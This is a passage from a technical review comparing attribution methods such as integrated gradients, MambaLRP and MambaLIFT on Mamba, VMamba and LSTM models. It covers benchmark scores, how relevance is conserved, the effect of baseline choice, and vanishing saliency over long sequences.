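| Emotion, 130M | −0.001 | −0.787 | 1.808 | 1.808 | 0.389 | 2.003 | 3.079 | 3.523 |
| Emotion, 1.4B | 0.000 | −0.409 | −1.852 | 2.010 | 1.483 | 4.706 | 5.199 | 5.397 |
| Emotion, 2.8B | 0.000 | −1.533 | −4.228 | 4.314 | 0.530 | 3.849 | 5.094 | 5.637 |

IG beats Gradient × Input in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and its score is always positive, so averaging gradients along the path helps. But MambaLRP beats IG in all twelve, and IG's score ranges from 17% of MambaLRP's (SST-2, 1.4B) to 77% (Emotion, 2.8B). This ratio is lowest for the 1.4B model on all four datasets, so it doesn't fall steadily with model size.

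SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. It matches or beats IG on the smallest model but has a negative score on both larger ones. Reversing a ranking swaps the two areas in the flipping score, which changes only the score's sign. SmoothGrad's ranking on Emotion, which scores −4.228, is therefore very informative but in reverse order, and flipping it would give a score of 4.228, about as good as IG's.

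Attention Rollout and MambaAttr build on the hidden attention tables of Ali and colleagues. Rollout combines the tables across layers, and MambaAttr also weights them by gradients. IG beats Rollout in six of the twelve combinations, but beats MambaAttr in only one. Neither attention method gives negative scores, so neither can distinguish a word that opposes the prediction from an irrelevant one. This should put them at a disadvantage when the least relevant words are removed first, but MambaAttr still usually beats IG.

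The table has no error bars, so its small differences deserve some caution. On SST-2, the random ranking gets −0.106 for the 1.4B model, about half the size of IG's 0.216. Some values repeat exactly, such as the 1.808 for both SmoothGrad and IG on Emotion. These repeats, which are also in the first version of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' paper, could be coincidences or copying errors. The paper describes masking only for pixels, so it's unclear what replaced the removed words. MambaLRP's lead over IG is too large and consistent for these problems to explain it.

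### How MambaLRP conserves relevance

MambaLRP is a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) method. LRP methods pass the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer in turn. The amount passed on, called relevance, should have the same total in every layer. LRP is meant to account for the output itself, whereas IG's completeness is a condition on the difference between two outputs.

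The starting point is Gradient × Input, applied at every layer. If a layer turns x into y and f is the final output, the total relevance before and after the layer is

R(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i and R(y) = Σ_i y_i · ∂f/∂y_i

The two totals agree for a linear layer without an offset, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found three places in a Mamba block where they differ.

The SiLU activation is the simplest case. Since y = x · σ(x), the gradient has one term from x and another from the sigmoid, and the second adds an error of x² · σ′(x) · ∂f/∂y to the Gradient × Input relevance. At x = 2, the activation outputs 1.76 but Gradient × Input gives 2.18, which is 24% too high. Treating σ(x) as a constant when taking the gradient corrects this, because the activation then only multiplies x by a fixed number, and the relevance is 1.76.

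In the recurrence, the error comes from gradients through the coefficients. At each step, the relevance of the old state h_(t−1) and the new token should add up to the relevance of what they produce, but the token's gradient also includes its effect on the step size, B_t, and C_t. Suppose a coordinate with A = −1 has the value 1, and a token with input x = 1 adds nothing to the state but sets the step size to 2x. The new state is exp(−2) = 0.135. Gradient × Input assigns all of this 0.135 to the old state, but also assigns −2 · exp(−2) = −0.271 to the token for its effect on the step size, so the total is −0.135 instead of 0.135. Each further step can add an error of this kind.

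Holding the coefficients constant removes the extra term. With the decay factor written as ā_t and the write coefficient as b̄_t, the relevance of one state coordinate divides in proportion to what each part contributed:

R(h_(t−1)) = ā_t h_(t−1) / (ā_t h_(t−1) + b̄_t u_t) · R(h_t)

R(u_t) = b̄_t u_t / (ā_t h_(t−1) + b̄_t u_t) · R(h_t)

The first formula omits the relevance that h_(t−1) receives from the output at its own position. If the old state contributes 0.135 and the token contributes 0.4, they get 25% and 75% of the relevance. Applying this rule from the last position back to the first gives the frozen-coefficient decomposition of the scan.

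The third error arises where the block multiplies the scan's output z_A by the gate z_B. If both depend linearly on the block's input once the other rules are in place, Gradient × Input counts their product twice, as it did for x_1 · x_2. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues rewrite the product as

y = ½ · z_A z_B + ½ · [z_A z_B]_constant

The value of y stays the same, but half of it no longer has a gradient. Each factor then gets half the product as its relevance, and the total is correct again.

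This takes only small changes to the code. The program computes the usual output, blocks the gradient through the quantities held constant, and runs Gradient × Input once. It treats the normalisation layers similarly. The bias terms in the linear and convolution layers still absorb some relevance, so conservation is approximate in a real model. On Medical BIOS with the 130M model and fast GPU code, an explanation took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 0.97 seconds for IG.

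### Which repairs matter

Leaving out one rule at a time shows that the recurrence rule matters most. On SST-2 with the 130M model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report a flipping score of 1.978 with all three rules, 1.943 without the SiLU rule, 1.721 without the gate rule, and 0.577 without the recurrence rule.

The ablation shows that gradients through the coefficients at a single point are harmful, but it doesn't test whether the averaged gradients that IG uses to give the coefficients credit are harmful too. The version without the recurrence rule uses the coefficients' gradients only at the real input, where the worked examples showed that they can be nearly zero or far too large. IG averages them along the path and scores 0.857 on the same model and data, even without the other two rules.

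Part of IG's deficit seems to have little to do with the recurrence. "LRP with LN-rule", another column in the table of scores, is in effect Gradient × Input with the normalisation layers' scale factor held constant. It leaves the gradients through the recurrence's coefficients in place, and still beats IG in all twelve combinations. For Emotion and the 1.4B model, this one change raises the score from −0.409 to 5.199, and the full set of MambaLRP rules adds only 0.2 more.

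The likely reason is that RMSNorm, as described earlier, makes the Gradient × Input scores of a token's coordinates nearly cancel when summed. The small remainder poorly reflects the token's importance. Holding the RMSNorm scale constant restores the missing relevance. IG also restores it, but much of it comes from the very start of the path, where the gates are far from their values on the actual input.

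The rules also interact. With the SiLU and gate rules but no recurrence rule, the SST-2 score is 0.577, lower than the 0.877 for the version with the LN rule but none of these three. The drop from 1.978 to 0.577 therefore does not isolate the recurrence rule's contribution.

### What constant gates leave out

Suppose a review calls the first hour dull "but" the ending wonderful, and "but" triggers a large step that erases the contribution of "dull" from the state. MambaLRP would give "dull" almost no relevance through that state and would give "but" none for the erasure. These scores wouldn't explain why a review containing "dull" was classified as positive. From a baseline with small steps, IG would give "dull" a sizeable negative score and "but" a positive score that largely offsets it.

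MambaLRP can still give "but" some relevance for the values it writes and for its half share in the multiplicative gate. That gate acts on the scan's output at its own position, so the half share doesn't account for changes to earlier values in the state.

The two kinds of gate also behave differently in the experiments. Instead of using the half-and-half rule, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried holding the multiplicative gate z_B constant, so that the scan got all the relevance. The SST-2 score fell to 1.577, which is worse than the 1.721 they got with no gate rule, when the relevance was counted twice. The relevance that passes through this gate therefore seems to carry useful information about which words matter. Holding a gate constant makes the relevance add up to the correct total, but it isn't always the best way to do so.

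The flipping test could favour either giving the recurrence's coefficients credit or holding them fixed. IG can credit a word for preserving or erasing the state, which does affect the output. But it can also give a high score to a word whose contribution later words have erased. Removing that word early in the test changes the output very little, which lowers the flipping score. The benchmark doesn't separate these effects. A cleaner comparison would run IG on the ordinary model and again with only the recurrence's coefficients held at their values for the real input, using the same baseline and number of steps. The difference between the two flipping scores would show whether crediting the coefficients helps or hurts.

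### Long texts and the passkey

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested explanations of long texts, but only with MambaLRP. They took 127 items of up to 8,192 tokens from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and had the pretrained 130M model continue each text with a ten-token summary. For each new token, they recorded the positions of the ten most relevant tokens. Most were among the last few tokens before the new one, but some were spread throughout the text. In one example with a 5,775-token context, the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, and the relevant tokens included dates from much earlier in the text.

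They conclude that Mamba can use long-range information. A high MambaLRP score is better evidence of this than a high IG score, because the frozen decomposition gives little relevance to a value that has decayed to almost zero. But every prediction has ten most relevant tokens, however small their scores, and the positions of those tokens don't show how much the output would change without the distant ones.

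A model can spread relevance over a long text without using the text well, as a comparison of Mamba with two larger Transformers illustrates. Llama-2 drew on the whole text more evenly than Mamba did, but its output became nonsense beyond 4,000 tokens, and its most relevant tokens were mostly line breaks and start markers. Llama-3 relied more than Mamba on tokens at middle distances.

In the passkey test, the model has to find a number hidden among repeated filler sentences, so the correct source is known. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a 2.8B model fine-tuned to follow instructions, with texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and the number at eleven different depths. They checked whether the two most relevant tokens included the hidden number, rather than only the top one, because the top token was usually the one before the answer. MambaLRP located the number accurately.

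It also found a case where the model seemed to take the correct answer from the wrong part of the text. The text gave the passkey as 6300, but also contained the instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". When the model produced the second part of the number, the relevance fell on the mention of the room. An ordinary accuracy score would count this as a success. Changing the number in one of the two places and seeing whether the answer changes would be a useful check on the explanation.

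### A test where MambaLRP does badly

Pitorro and Treviso found a much less favourable result for MambaLRP on a copying task. They trained Mamba models from scratch to repeat a sequence, so that each output token has one known source, and checked whether attribution methods ranked that source above the other tokens. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 when the correct sources always rank first and 0.5 for random scores. On the original Mamba, MambaLRP scored 0.40, the hidden attention method scored 0.84, and the variants of their own method, LaTIM, scored between 0.85 and 0.88.

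LaTIM also holds the recurrence's coefficients and the multiplicative gate at their real values, so this result isn't an argument against constant gates. LaTIM splits a block's output vector at one position into a vector for each earlier token and, in its simplest form, scores each token by the length of its vector, regardless of its direction. MambaLRP instead tracks signed contributions to one output's score.

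This might explain why MambaLRP scored below chance, since any correct sources with negative relevance would drop to the bottom of the ranking. Another of Pitorro and Treviso's measures, which counts how many of the correct sources are near the top, fits this explanation. MambaLRP scored 0.20 on it, about the same as hidden attention's 0.22. The best LaTIM variant scored 0.36, so none of the methods did very well on this measure with this model.

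The copying test measures whether a method identifies where the information came from, while the flipping test measures whether it predicts which removals change the output. Removing a filler token that helps preserve the source information can change the output, so a method should highlight that token in the flipping test, even though the copying test would count this as a mistake.

Pitorro and Treviso didn't include IG. In the hundred-step keeping case, IG attributes 11% of the output to the first token and less than 1% to each later token, so the source still ranks first. With a thousand later tokens and the same step sizes, the first token's share falls to about 1.1% and each later token's to about 0.1%. IG could therefore do reasonably well at finding the source in a copying task even where its percentages are misleading. This prediction comes from a model with a single state coordinate,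 and a trained model may behave differently.

### Since 2024

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that applied IG to Mamba-2, Mamba-3 or hybrid language models (which combine Mamba layers with attention) over texts of thousands of tokens. The evidence for IG on Mamba language models still comes from the 2024 benchmark, which uses short texts and an unstated baseline. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares explanations of image models with where people look, also notes that few studies examine explanation methods for Mamba in depth.

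Researchers have extended other methods to the newer designs. LaTIM works on Mamba-2, with a best AUC of 0.98 on the copying task. Pitorro and Treviso note that MambaLRP is defined only for the original Mamba. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a form of LRP for any architecture, which passes relevance back through each operation the software records during a forward pass. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) uses causal localisation to study Mamba-2.

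The closest later work on IG itself is on images. Kakati and Puhan ran IG on two sizes of VMamba and state which baseline they used.

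## Integrated gradients on VMamba with matched references

Complete methods that start from different baselines divide up different totals, so their scores are hard to compare. In a November 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, Kakati and Puhan run IG and their own method, MambaLIFT, from the same references. They also test MambaLRP, a method by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues that holds the recurrence's coefficients constant. It explains the logit itself and needs no reference.

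### The models and the test

The classifier in *VMamba* (2024) merges the results of its four scans. A patch near the start of one scan can be near the end of another, so the patch's score combines early and late positions. The first block works on a 56 × 56 grid, so each of its scans is 3,136 steps long.

Kakati and Puhan used the released VMamba-T and the larger VMamba-B without retraining them. They took 2,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, used 1,000 for calibration and held out the other 1,000 for the final test. They chose all settings on VMamba-T and kept them for VMamba-B. They used every method to explain the logit of the predicted class, and ran IG with 30 steps.

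The main test replaces a tenth of the pixels at a time with the mean colour. It ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so pixels that have large negative scores are replaced early, even though replacing them should raise the logit. This probably hurts methods that produce many large scores of opposite sign, as IG does in the erasing case of the hundred-step example.

The flipping scores on the held-out photographs were:

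| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.117 | −0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.359 | 1.068 |
| IG, mean-colour baseline | 0.420 | 0.488 |
| IG, four noise baselines | 2.539 | 2.684 |
| LRP with LN-rule | 0.944 | 0.878 |
| MambaLRP | 3.876 | 3.716 |
| MambaLIFT, four noise references | 4.160 | 3.810 |

Changing the baseline multiplies IG's score on VMamba-T by six. With the mean colour as the baseline, the score is positive for only 58% of the photographs, compared with 50% for a random ranking. With four images of random noise, it is positive for 97%. Whether IG beats SmoothGrad and LRP with the LN-rule also depends on the baseline, but MambaLRP and MambaLIFT score well above it with both.

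### Pixels that match the baseline

IG multiplies the average gradient by x_i − x_i′, so a pixel that has the same value in the picture and the baseline gets a score of zero, however large its gradient. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a reading of zero, IG from an all-zero baseline attributes none of the predicted risk to blood sugar, although such a reading would be fatal. Likewise, IG from a black baseline gives the black parts of a killer whale a score of zero.

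Any single colour has this problem. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) avoids it by averaging over many reference images from a data set. Using four random noise images works similarly, because a pixel may match one of them but is very unlikely to match all four.

This can't explain IG's low score with the mean-colour baseline, however, because the test also replaces pixels with the mean colour. A pixel that already has that colour doesn't change, so zero is the right attribution for it. Using the same colour for the baseline and the replacement should even help IG. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for a linear model, IG gives the best possible order for removing features, most relevant first, when the replacement is zero, which is the mean colour in VMamba's normalised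 input.

The mean colour also has some use as a reference. With it, a version of MambaLIFT scored 2.05 on the calibration photographs, while IG scored 0.32. IG's low score may be due to its path. Near a flat image the contrast is very faint, and VMamba's normalisation layers may amplify it quickly, as RMSNorm does near a zero embedding. Much of the change would then happen in a short stretch that 30 steps cover poorly. A noise image has strong contrast from the start. Kakati and Puhan don't report IG's completeness gap, so it's unclear how much of the low score is numerical error. Rerunning the mean-colour baseline with several hundred steps would help settle this.

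### How much of the lead comes from the convolutions

Both MambaLRP and MambaLIFT have a parameter γ that changes how relevance passes through convolution layers. In LRP, a positive γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. IG has no such parameter, so matching the references doesn't match everything else. The calibration scores on VMamba-T show how much this matters:

| Method | Mean colour | Blurred picture | Four noise images |
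|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.32 | 2.11 | 2.52 |
| MambaLIFT, γ = 0 | 2.05 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| MambaLIFT, γ = 0.15 | 3.75 | 3.74 | 4.10 |

With noise references, MambaLIFT leads IG by 1.58 at its chosen setting but by only 0.27 when the convolution parameter γ is zero, so about five sixths of the lead comes from γ. MambaLRP scored 1.89 with γ at zero, below IG's 2.52, and 3.85 with γ at 0.25.

So the large gap on the held-out photographs is poor evidence that IG handles the recurrence badly. With good references and no special treatment of the convolutions, IG is close to MambaLIFT and ahead of MambaLRP. It's also much faster than MambaLIFT. Explaining a VMamba-T prediction took 0.19 seconds with IG and 0.06 seconds with MambaLRP. MambaLIFT took 3.2 seconds with its four references in one batch and 8.7 seconds when they were run one after another.

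### A different replacement

Kakati and Puhan repeated the test using blurred pixels instead of the mean colour, without changing the attribution maps. With the mean colour, MambaLIFT had led MambaLRP by 0.28 on VMamba-T and 0.09 on VMamba-B. With blurring, the 95% interval for the difference was 0.003 to 0.118 on VMamba-T and −0.029 to 0.087 on VMamba-B. By the criteria they had set in advance, which allow a margin of 0.10, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on VMamba-T and equivalent to it on VMamba-B. They had chosen both methods' settings using the mean-colour test, so the blurred test is the more independent check. MambaLIFT still led IG with noise baselines by roughly 1.0 to 1.3.

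In a linear model, the replacement can change which method performs best. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by w_i · x_i, where w_i is the feature's weight and x_i is its value, so the best ranking of features uses that product. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by w_i/2 on average, so the best ranking uses the weight alone. Picard and colleagues prove that with this noise the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal, rather than IG. They also compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking of methods depended heavily on the replacement. A measure that combines both removal orders, as the flipping score does, didn't fully remove this dependence.

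### Rules for products

MambaLIFT builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a reference, records the change in every unit, and passes credit back one operation at a time. At each operation it computes a multiplier, which is the credit divided by the change.

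Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that DeepLIFT usually approximates IG well, especially in simple models. But it diverged from IG and lost completeness on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. In their formulation, DeepLIFT applies the ordinary gradient to a product, which can count the product twice.

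MambaLIFT adds rules that preserve the total. For two factors a and b with reference values a⁰ and b⁰, the change in the product splits into

credit of a = ½(b⁰ + b) · (a − a⁰)

credit of b = ½(a⁰ + a) · (b − b⁰)

Suppose a decay factor falls from 0.9 at the reference to 0.5 at the real input, while the state it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.9 to 1.5. Integrated gradients attributes 0.7 · 2 = 1.4 to the state and 2 · (−0.4) = −0.8 to the decay factor, which add up to the change of 0.6.

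A token's write to the state is a product of three factors, the step size, B_t and u_t. Kakati and Puhan divide its change by the Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders of switching the factors. For factors a, b and c, with δ for each factor's change from its reference value, the credit of a is

δa · [b⁰c⁰ + ½(c⁰ · δb + b⁰ · δc) + ⅓ · δb · δc]

and the other two formulas are analogous. If all three reference values are zero, each factor gets a third of the product.

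IG and MambaLIFT split a single product in exactly the same way if its factors change linearly along the path, because the integrals of α and α² along the path are ½ and ⅓. Their differences arise when many operations follow one another.

### Carrying credit back through the state

Each token's update multiplies the old state by a decay factor and adds the new write. Under the two-factor rule, the old state's multiplier is the new state's multiplier times the average of the reference and input decay factors (the midpoint rule). The old state also receives credit from the readout at its own position. A step size receives credit both for the decay it causes and for the write it scales, and MambaLIFT adds the two before passing the sum further back.

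In the erasing case of the hundred-step example, the decay factors of 0.990 at the baseline and 0.905 at the real input average to 0.9474, so the first token gets

v · 0.9474¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0045v

The later tokens together get −0.0045v, and the attributions for all tokens sum to the output of 0.000045v. Both methods are complete, but IG gives the first token 0.0409v, the logarithmic mean found earlier, which is nine times what the other method gives it.

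The gap arises because the midpoint rule averages each decay factor over the path and then multiplies the averages, while IG multiplies the factors at each point and then averages the products. All the factors are high together near the baseline, and their product there is far larger than the product of the averages. The curvature of the exponential contributes little to the gap, since IG would still give the first token 0.0423v if each decay factor changed linearly along the path.

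The two methods also differ on the hundred later tokens. IG gives each of them −0.00041v. The midpoint rule gives the first −0.00020v and the last −0.000002v, about 95 times less. This is because the rule credits each decay factor in proportion to the average of the old state at the reference and at the input. The state at the reference is zero throughout, and the state at the input has almost vanished by the last token. So MambaLIFT violates the condition that interchangeable inputs get equal scores, which Sundararajan and colleagues used to justify the straight path. In VMamba, scans in opposite directions may partly reduce this difference.

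If the later tokens keep the value instead of erasing it, the first token again gets 0.0045v, and the later tokens get 0.363v. Like IG, MambaLIFT gives the first token the same score whether the output depends on it completely or hardly at all.

### Equal totals and different maps

Kakati and Puhan altered one part of MambaLIFT at a time and measured how the map of scores changed. Using only the input's or only the reference's decay factors conserves the total, but lowers the correlation with the midpoint map to 0.94 for the input's factors and 0.54 for the reference's. With the reference's factors, the difference between the two maps had 1.26 times the norm of the midpoint map.

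The choice of rule for three factors matters less if the rule treats them nearly symmetrically. Splitting the write into two nested products gave correlations above 0.99 with the Shapley split. Switching the factors in a fixed order gave correlations of 0.83 or 0.85, although the total was again correct.

The choice of reference had a much larger effect. The table gives the average change in the logit and the rank correlation of each map with the mean-colour map, with γ at zero:

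| Reference | Change in logit | Correlation with mean-colour map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Strongly blurred picture | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| One noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The black image and the mean colour give almost the same total on average, but their maps of which pixels matter are barely correlated. A lightly blurred picture also had a correlation of 0.11, though its total was only 5.28 because much of the content was still visible. These correlations come from MambaLIFT, so they don't directly measure IG's sensitivity. IG's own scores on the calibration photographs range from 0.32 to 2.52 depending on the baseline, which suggests that its maps change a lot too.

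Conservation is also a weak test of whether the code is correct. Kakati and Puhan deliberately introduced four errors into their program. One was a wrong derivative for SiLU at points where the input and the reference coincide. The scores still added up because the wrong multiplier was applied to a change of zero. A separate test caught the error by moving the reference very close to the input, where the multipliers should approach ordinary gradients.

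MambaLRP shows that attribution scores can rank inputs well without summing exactly to the model's output. In the median photograph, the sum of its scores differed from the VMamba-T logit by 31%, partly because biases absorb relevance, but it still performed better than IG in the flipping test.

### How far the credit travels

Another experiment truncated the memory, so that a patch received credit only from readouts within a fixed number of scan steps after it entered the state. With a window of zero steps, where a patch received credit only at its own position, the scores added up to 71% of the change in the logit, and their map had a correlation of 0.78 with the full, untruncated map. With four steps, the correlation rose to 0.86 but the total fell to 62%, which suggests that some of the credit at short distances was negative. With 64 steps, the total was 101% and the correlation 0.98.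 With 256 steps, the correlation was 0.998.

Short windows therefore change the result, but the last few thousand steps of the longest scans add very little to the ranking. In several middle blocks, the relevance-weighted average distance that credit travelled was 24 to 41 steps. VMamba's scans are long enough to test IG on long recurrences, but this model seems to rely mostly on nearby steps.

The residual connections also limit what we can learn about the scan from these experiments. In every block, the largest share of relevance, between 38% and 84%, went through the residual path without entering the scan or the layers after it.

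### Resetting memory and selection

Kakati and Puhan tested whether removing a mechanism with a high score changes the output a lot. They reset one mechanism in one block to its reference value, left all other computations unchanged, and measured the fall in the logit. To reset memory, they replaced the old state with the reference state at each step, so that differences from the reference couldn't travel along the scan. To reset selection, they returned the step size, B_t and C_t to their reference values together.

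The rank correlations between relevance and the fall in the logit were:

| Mechanism reset | Noise references | Mean colour | Blurred picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Selection (step size, B_t and C_t) | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Step size alone | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Values written to the state | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Whole scan branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

For memory and selection, relevance had almost no power to predict the effect of a reset. In another test on 250 photographs, Kakati and Puhan reset memory in all blocks at once. With noise references, MambaLIFT had attributed 30% of the change in the logit to memory, but the reset raised the logit by 29% of that change. With the mean colour as the reference, the figures were 10% and 25%. Memory's positive share therefore didn't predict the effect of removing it. The rise doesn't prove that memory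 normally works against the prediction, though, because a reset can produce a combination of states that never occurs in ordinary use.

The distance from the reference explains part of this. When Kakati and Puhan moved the reference very close to the input and set γ to zero, relevance and the effect of a reset agreed to within 0.14%. Over larger distances, the mechanisms interact. The effect of resetting the whole scan branch differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of resetting its parts separately. A complete attribution method has to assign this joint effect among the mechanisms, while a single reset measures it in only one context.

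The hundred-step erasing case has the same mismatch. MambaLIFT attributes −0.0045v to the later tokens and IG attributes −0.0408v, but resetting all their step sizes to the baseline raises the output by 0.368v.

A theorem leads to a similar conclusion for IG. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are complete and that treat each feature separately when the model has no interactions. These include IG and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. If the class of possible models is rich enough, these methods cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds to changes in a feature near the real input. Models that behave very differently near the input can get the same score, because the score also depends on the model's behaviour near a distant baseline.

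This worst-case result doesn't imply that IG scores are uninformative in every trained network. If the flipping score is positive for 97% of photographs, IG is clearly better than guessing at the task that score measures. But neither completeness nor a good flipping score justifies reading a token's IG score as the effect of changing that token. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on the relevant changed inputs. For a recurrence, that could mean resetting a step size or replacing an early token.

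### State size and the output gate

The VMamba models in these experiments have one state coordinate per channel and no output gate. The original Mamba has 16 coordinates per channel and multiplies the scan's output by a gate. Kakati and Puhan say they have not yet established whether their results extend to such models.

The state size could strongly affect the comparison with IG. In the erasing case, for a coordinate with A = −1, IG gives the first token nine times as much credit as the midpoint rule does. For A = −2, IG gives the token 0.0075v and the midpoint rule gives it 0.000025v, a ratio of 300. The fastest coordinates of a Mamba layer start at A = −16. The two rules would differ by a much larger ratio there, though both scores would be tiny if the baseline also decays that quickly. The rules would disagree less on slow coordinates, so the overall difference in a trained language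 model depends on which coordinates it uses.

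## Early inputs in trained models: LSTMs and VideoMamba

With ordinary photographs or texts, nobody knows which inputs a trained model uses, so it's hard to tell whether a low score for a distant input is correct. Synthetic data make this easier because the experimenters decide where the useful information is. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) uses such data to study LSTMs, which carry a gated memory from step to step much as Mamba does.

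### Features planted early, midway and late

Each example was a series of 100 steps with 100 features per step, filled with random noise. Ismail and colleagues added 1 to a block of features and steps for one class and subtracted 1 from it for the other. The block lay in the first 30 steps, between steps 30 and 70, or in the last 30. An LSTM predicted the class from the series. Its saliency map, which gives the absolute value of the plain gradient for every feature at every step, should highlight the block.

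They scored the map by its weighted Jaccard similarity to the absolute values of the input, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The table gives this similarity, followed by the model's accuracy:

| Model | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 / 53.4% | 0.000 / 98.6% | 0.019 / 100% |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 / 99.9% | 0.001 / 100% | 0.002 / 100% |
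| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 / 100% | 0.048 / 100% | 0.045 / 100% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 / 100% | 0.124 / 100% | 0.110 / 100% |

The standard LSTM's similarity is zero for both the early and the middle block, but for different reasons. With the early block, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It hadn't learned to use the block, so a correct map wouldn't highlight it. The model must have used the middle block, because its accuracy there was 98.6%, but the gradient didn't show this.

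Distance may not be the only cause of that failure. The similarity formula also depends on the overall size of the gradients, so a model with tiny gradients everywhere scores near zero wherever the block lies. The LSTM with max pooling, which passes on each hidden unit's largest value over the series, classified all three datasets almost perfectly, but its similarity was only 0.002 even for the late block.

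A test on brain scans gives better evidence that the gradient missed features the model used. Each series recorded a person performing a task and then resting, and models trained only on the rest period couldn't identify the task. Yet more than 70% of the standard LSTM's top 10% of features by saliency came from the rest period. Removing that top 10% lowered its accuracy by 2%. When the features removed were instead those picked out by the map of an LSTM with input-cell attention, the standard LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The standard LSTM therefore relied on features that its map ranked too low. Some of the saliency in the rest period could still be genuine, because a change in an uninformative input can alter the gates and erase what the memory holds.

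### The gradient through the forget gate

An LSTM has a cell state c_t and an output h_t:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate i_t sets how much of the new content c̃_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network. All three lie between 0 and 1.

The effect of an early input on the last output runs through the product of the derivatives ∂h_i/∂h_(i−1) over all the steps in between. Each derivative contains several terms with recurrent weight matrices, because the previous output helps to set every gate. Ismail and colleagues argue that these terms vanish over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the matrices is below 1. What remains is

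∂h_t/∂h_(t−1) ≈ o_t · (1 − tanh²(c_t)) · f_t

Every factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks with distance.

This formula overstates the loss. The cell state passes from one step to the next without going through the output gate, so the direct route multiplies only the forget gates:

∂c_T/∂c_t ≈ f_(t+1) · f_(t+2) · … · f_T

The output gate and the tanh apply only once, at the end. With forget gates of 0.9, their product after 70 steps is 0.06%. With forget gates of 0.99, it is 49%. Whether saliency vanishes therefore depends on the gate values learned in training. The product has the same role as Mamba's retention factor, although an LSTM's gates also depend on its previous output, while a Mamba layer's coefficients depend only on its input.

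The 2019 experiments tested only the plain gradient. Ismail and colleagues chose it to represent more complex methods because Ancona and colleagues had shown that several of them amount to backpropagation with a modified gradient. This argument is weak for IG, which also uses gradients from the part of the path where the output is still changing.

### Integrated gradients on LSTMs, and attempts at a fix

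*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady et al., 2020), a later benchmark, did include IG among the ten attribution methods it compared on synthetic series of 50 steps with 50 features each. It reports results for models with more than 95% accuracy, which largely excludes models that never learned the task. It also replaced the top-ranked features with fresh draws from the original noise, so the altered inputs still resembled the training data.

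For LSTMs, no attribution method's ranking reduced accuracy clearly more than a random ranking did. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method did. Across the networks, the methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every feature in them. This failure to distinguish between features matters less for text, where people usually add up the scores of a token's coordinates anyway.

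One proposed remedy, input-cell attention from the 2019 paper, changes the network so that the LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at every step. This gives the gradient a direct route from the last step to each earlier input. Applying the attention only to the last ten steps preserved saliency for longer, but it still vanished eventually.

The 2020 benchmark instead changes the attribution method. It masks each time step, measures how much the whole saliency map changes, does the same for each feature, and multiplies the two results. On a convolutional network and a middle block, this raised the gradient's combined precision and recall score from 0.331 to 0.399, but required much more computation.

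A third remedy changes the training. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) repeatedly mask the features with the smallest gradients and train the model to give the same output without them. On an LSTM, averaged over ten kinds of synthetic data, IG's precision rose from 0.083 below random with ordinary training to 0.024 below random with saliency guided training, and its recall rose from 0.062 to 0.121 above random. When they repeated the test with early, middle and late blocks, the bias towards late steps disappeared.

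Changing the network's design had a larger effect than changing its training. With input-cell attention and ordinary training, IG's precision was already 0.188 above random. But either change produces a different model, which may use its inputs differently, so a good attribution map of the new LSTM is weak evidence about which inputs the original used.

### The order of the scan in VideoMamba

VideoMamba, a classifier for short videos, is a test case with a selective recurrence. It divides each frame into 196 patches, so a 16-frame clip has 3,136 patch tokens and a 32-frame clip has 6,272. An extra class token comes first in the sequence, and the model makes its prediction from that position.

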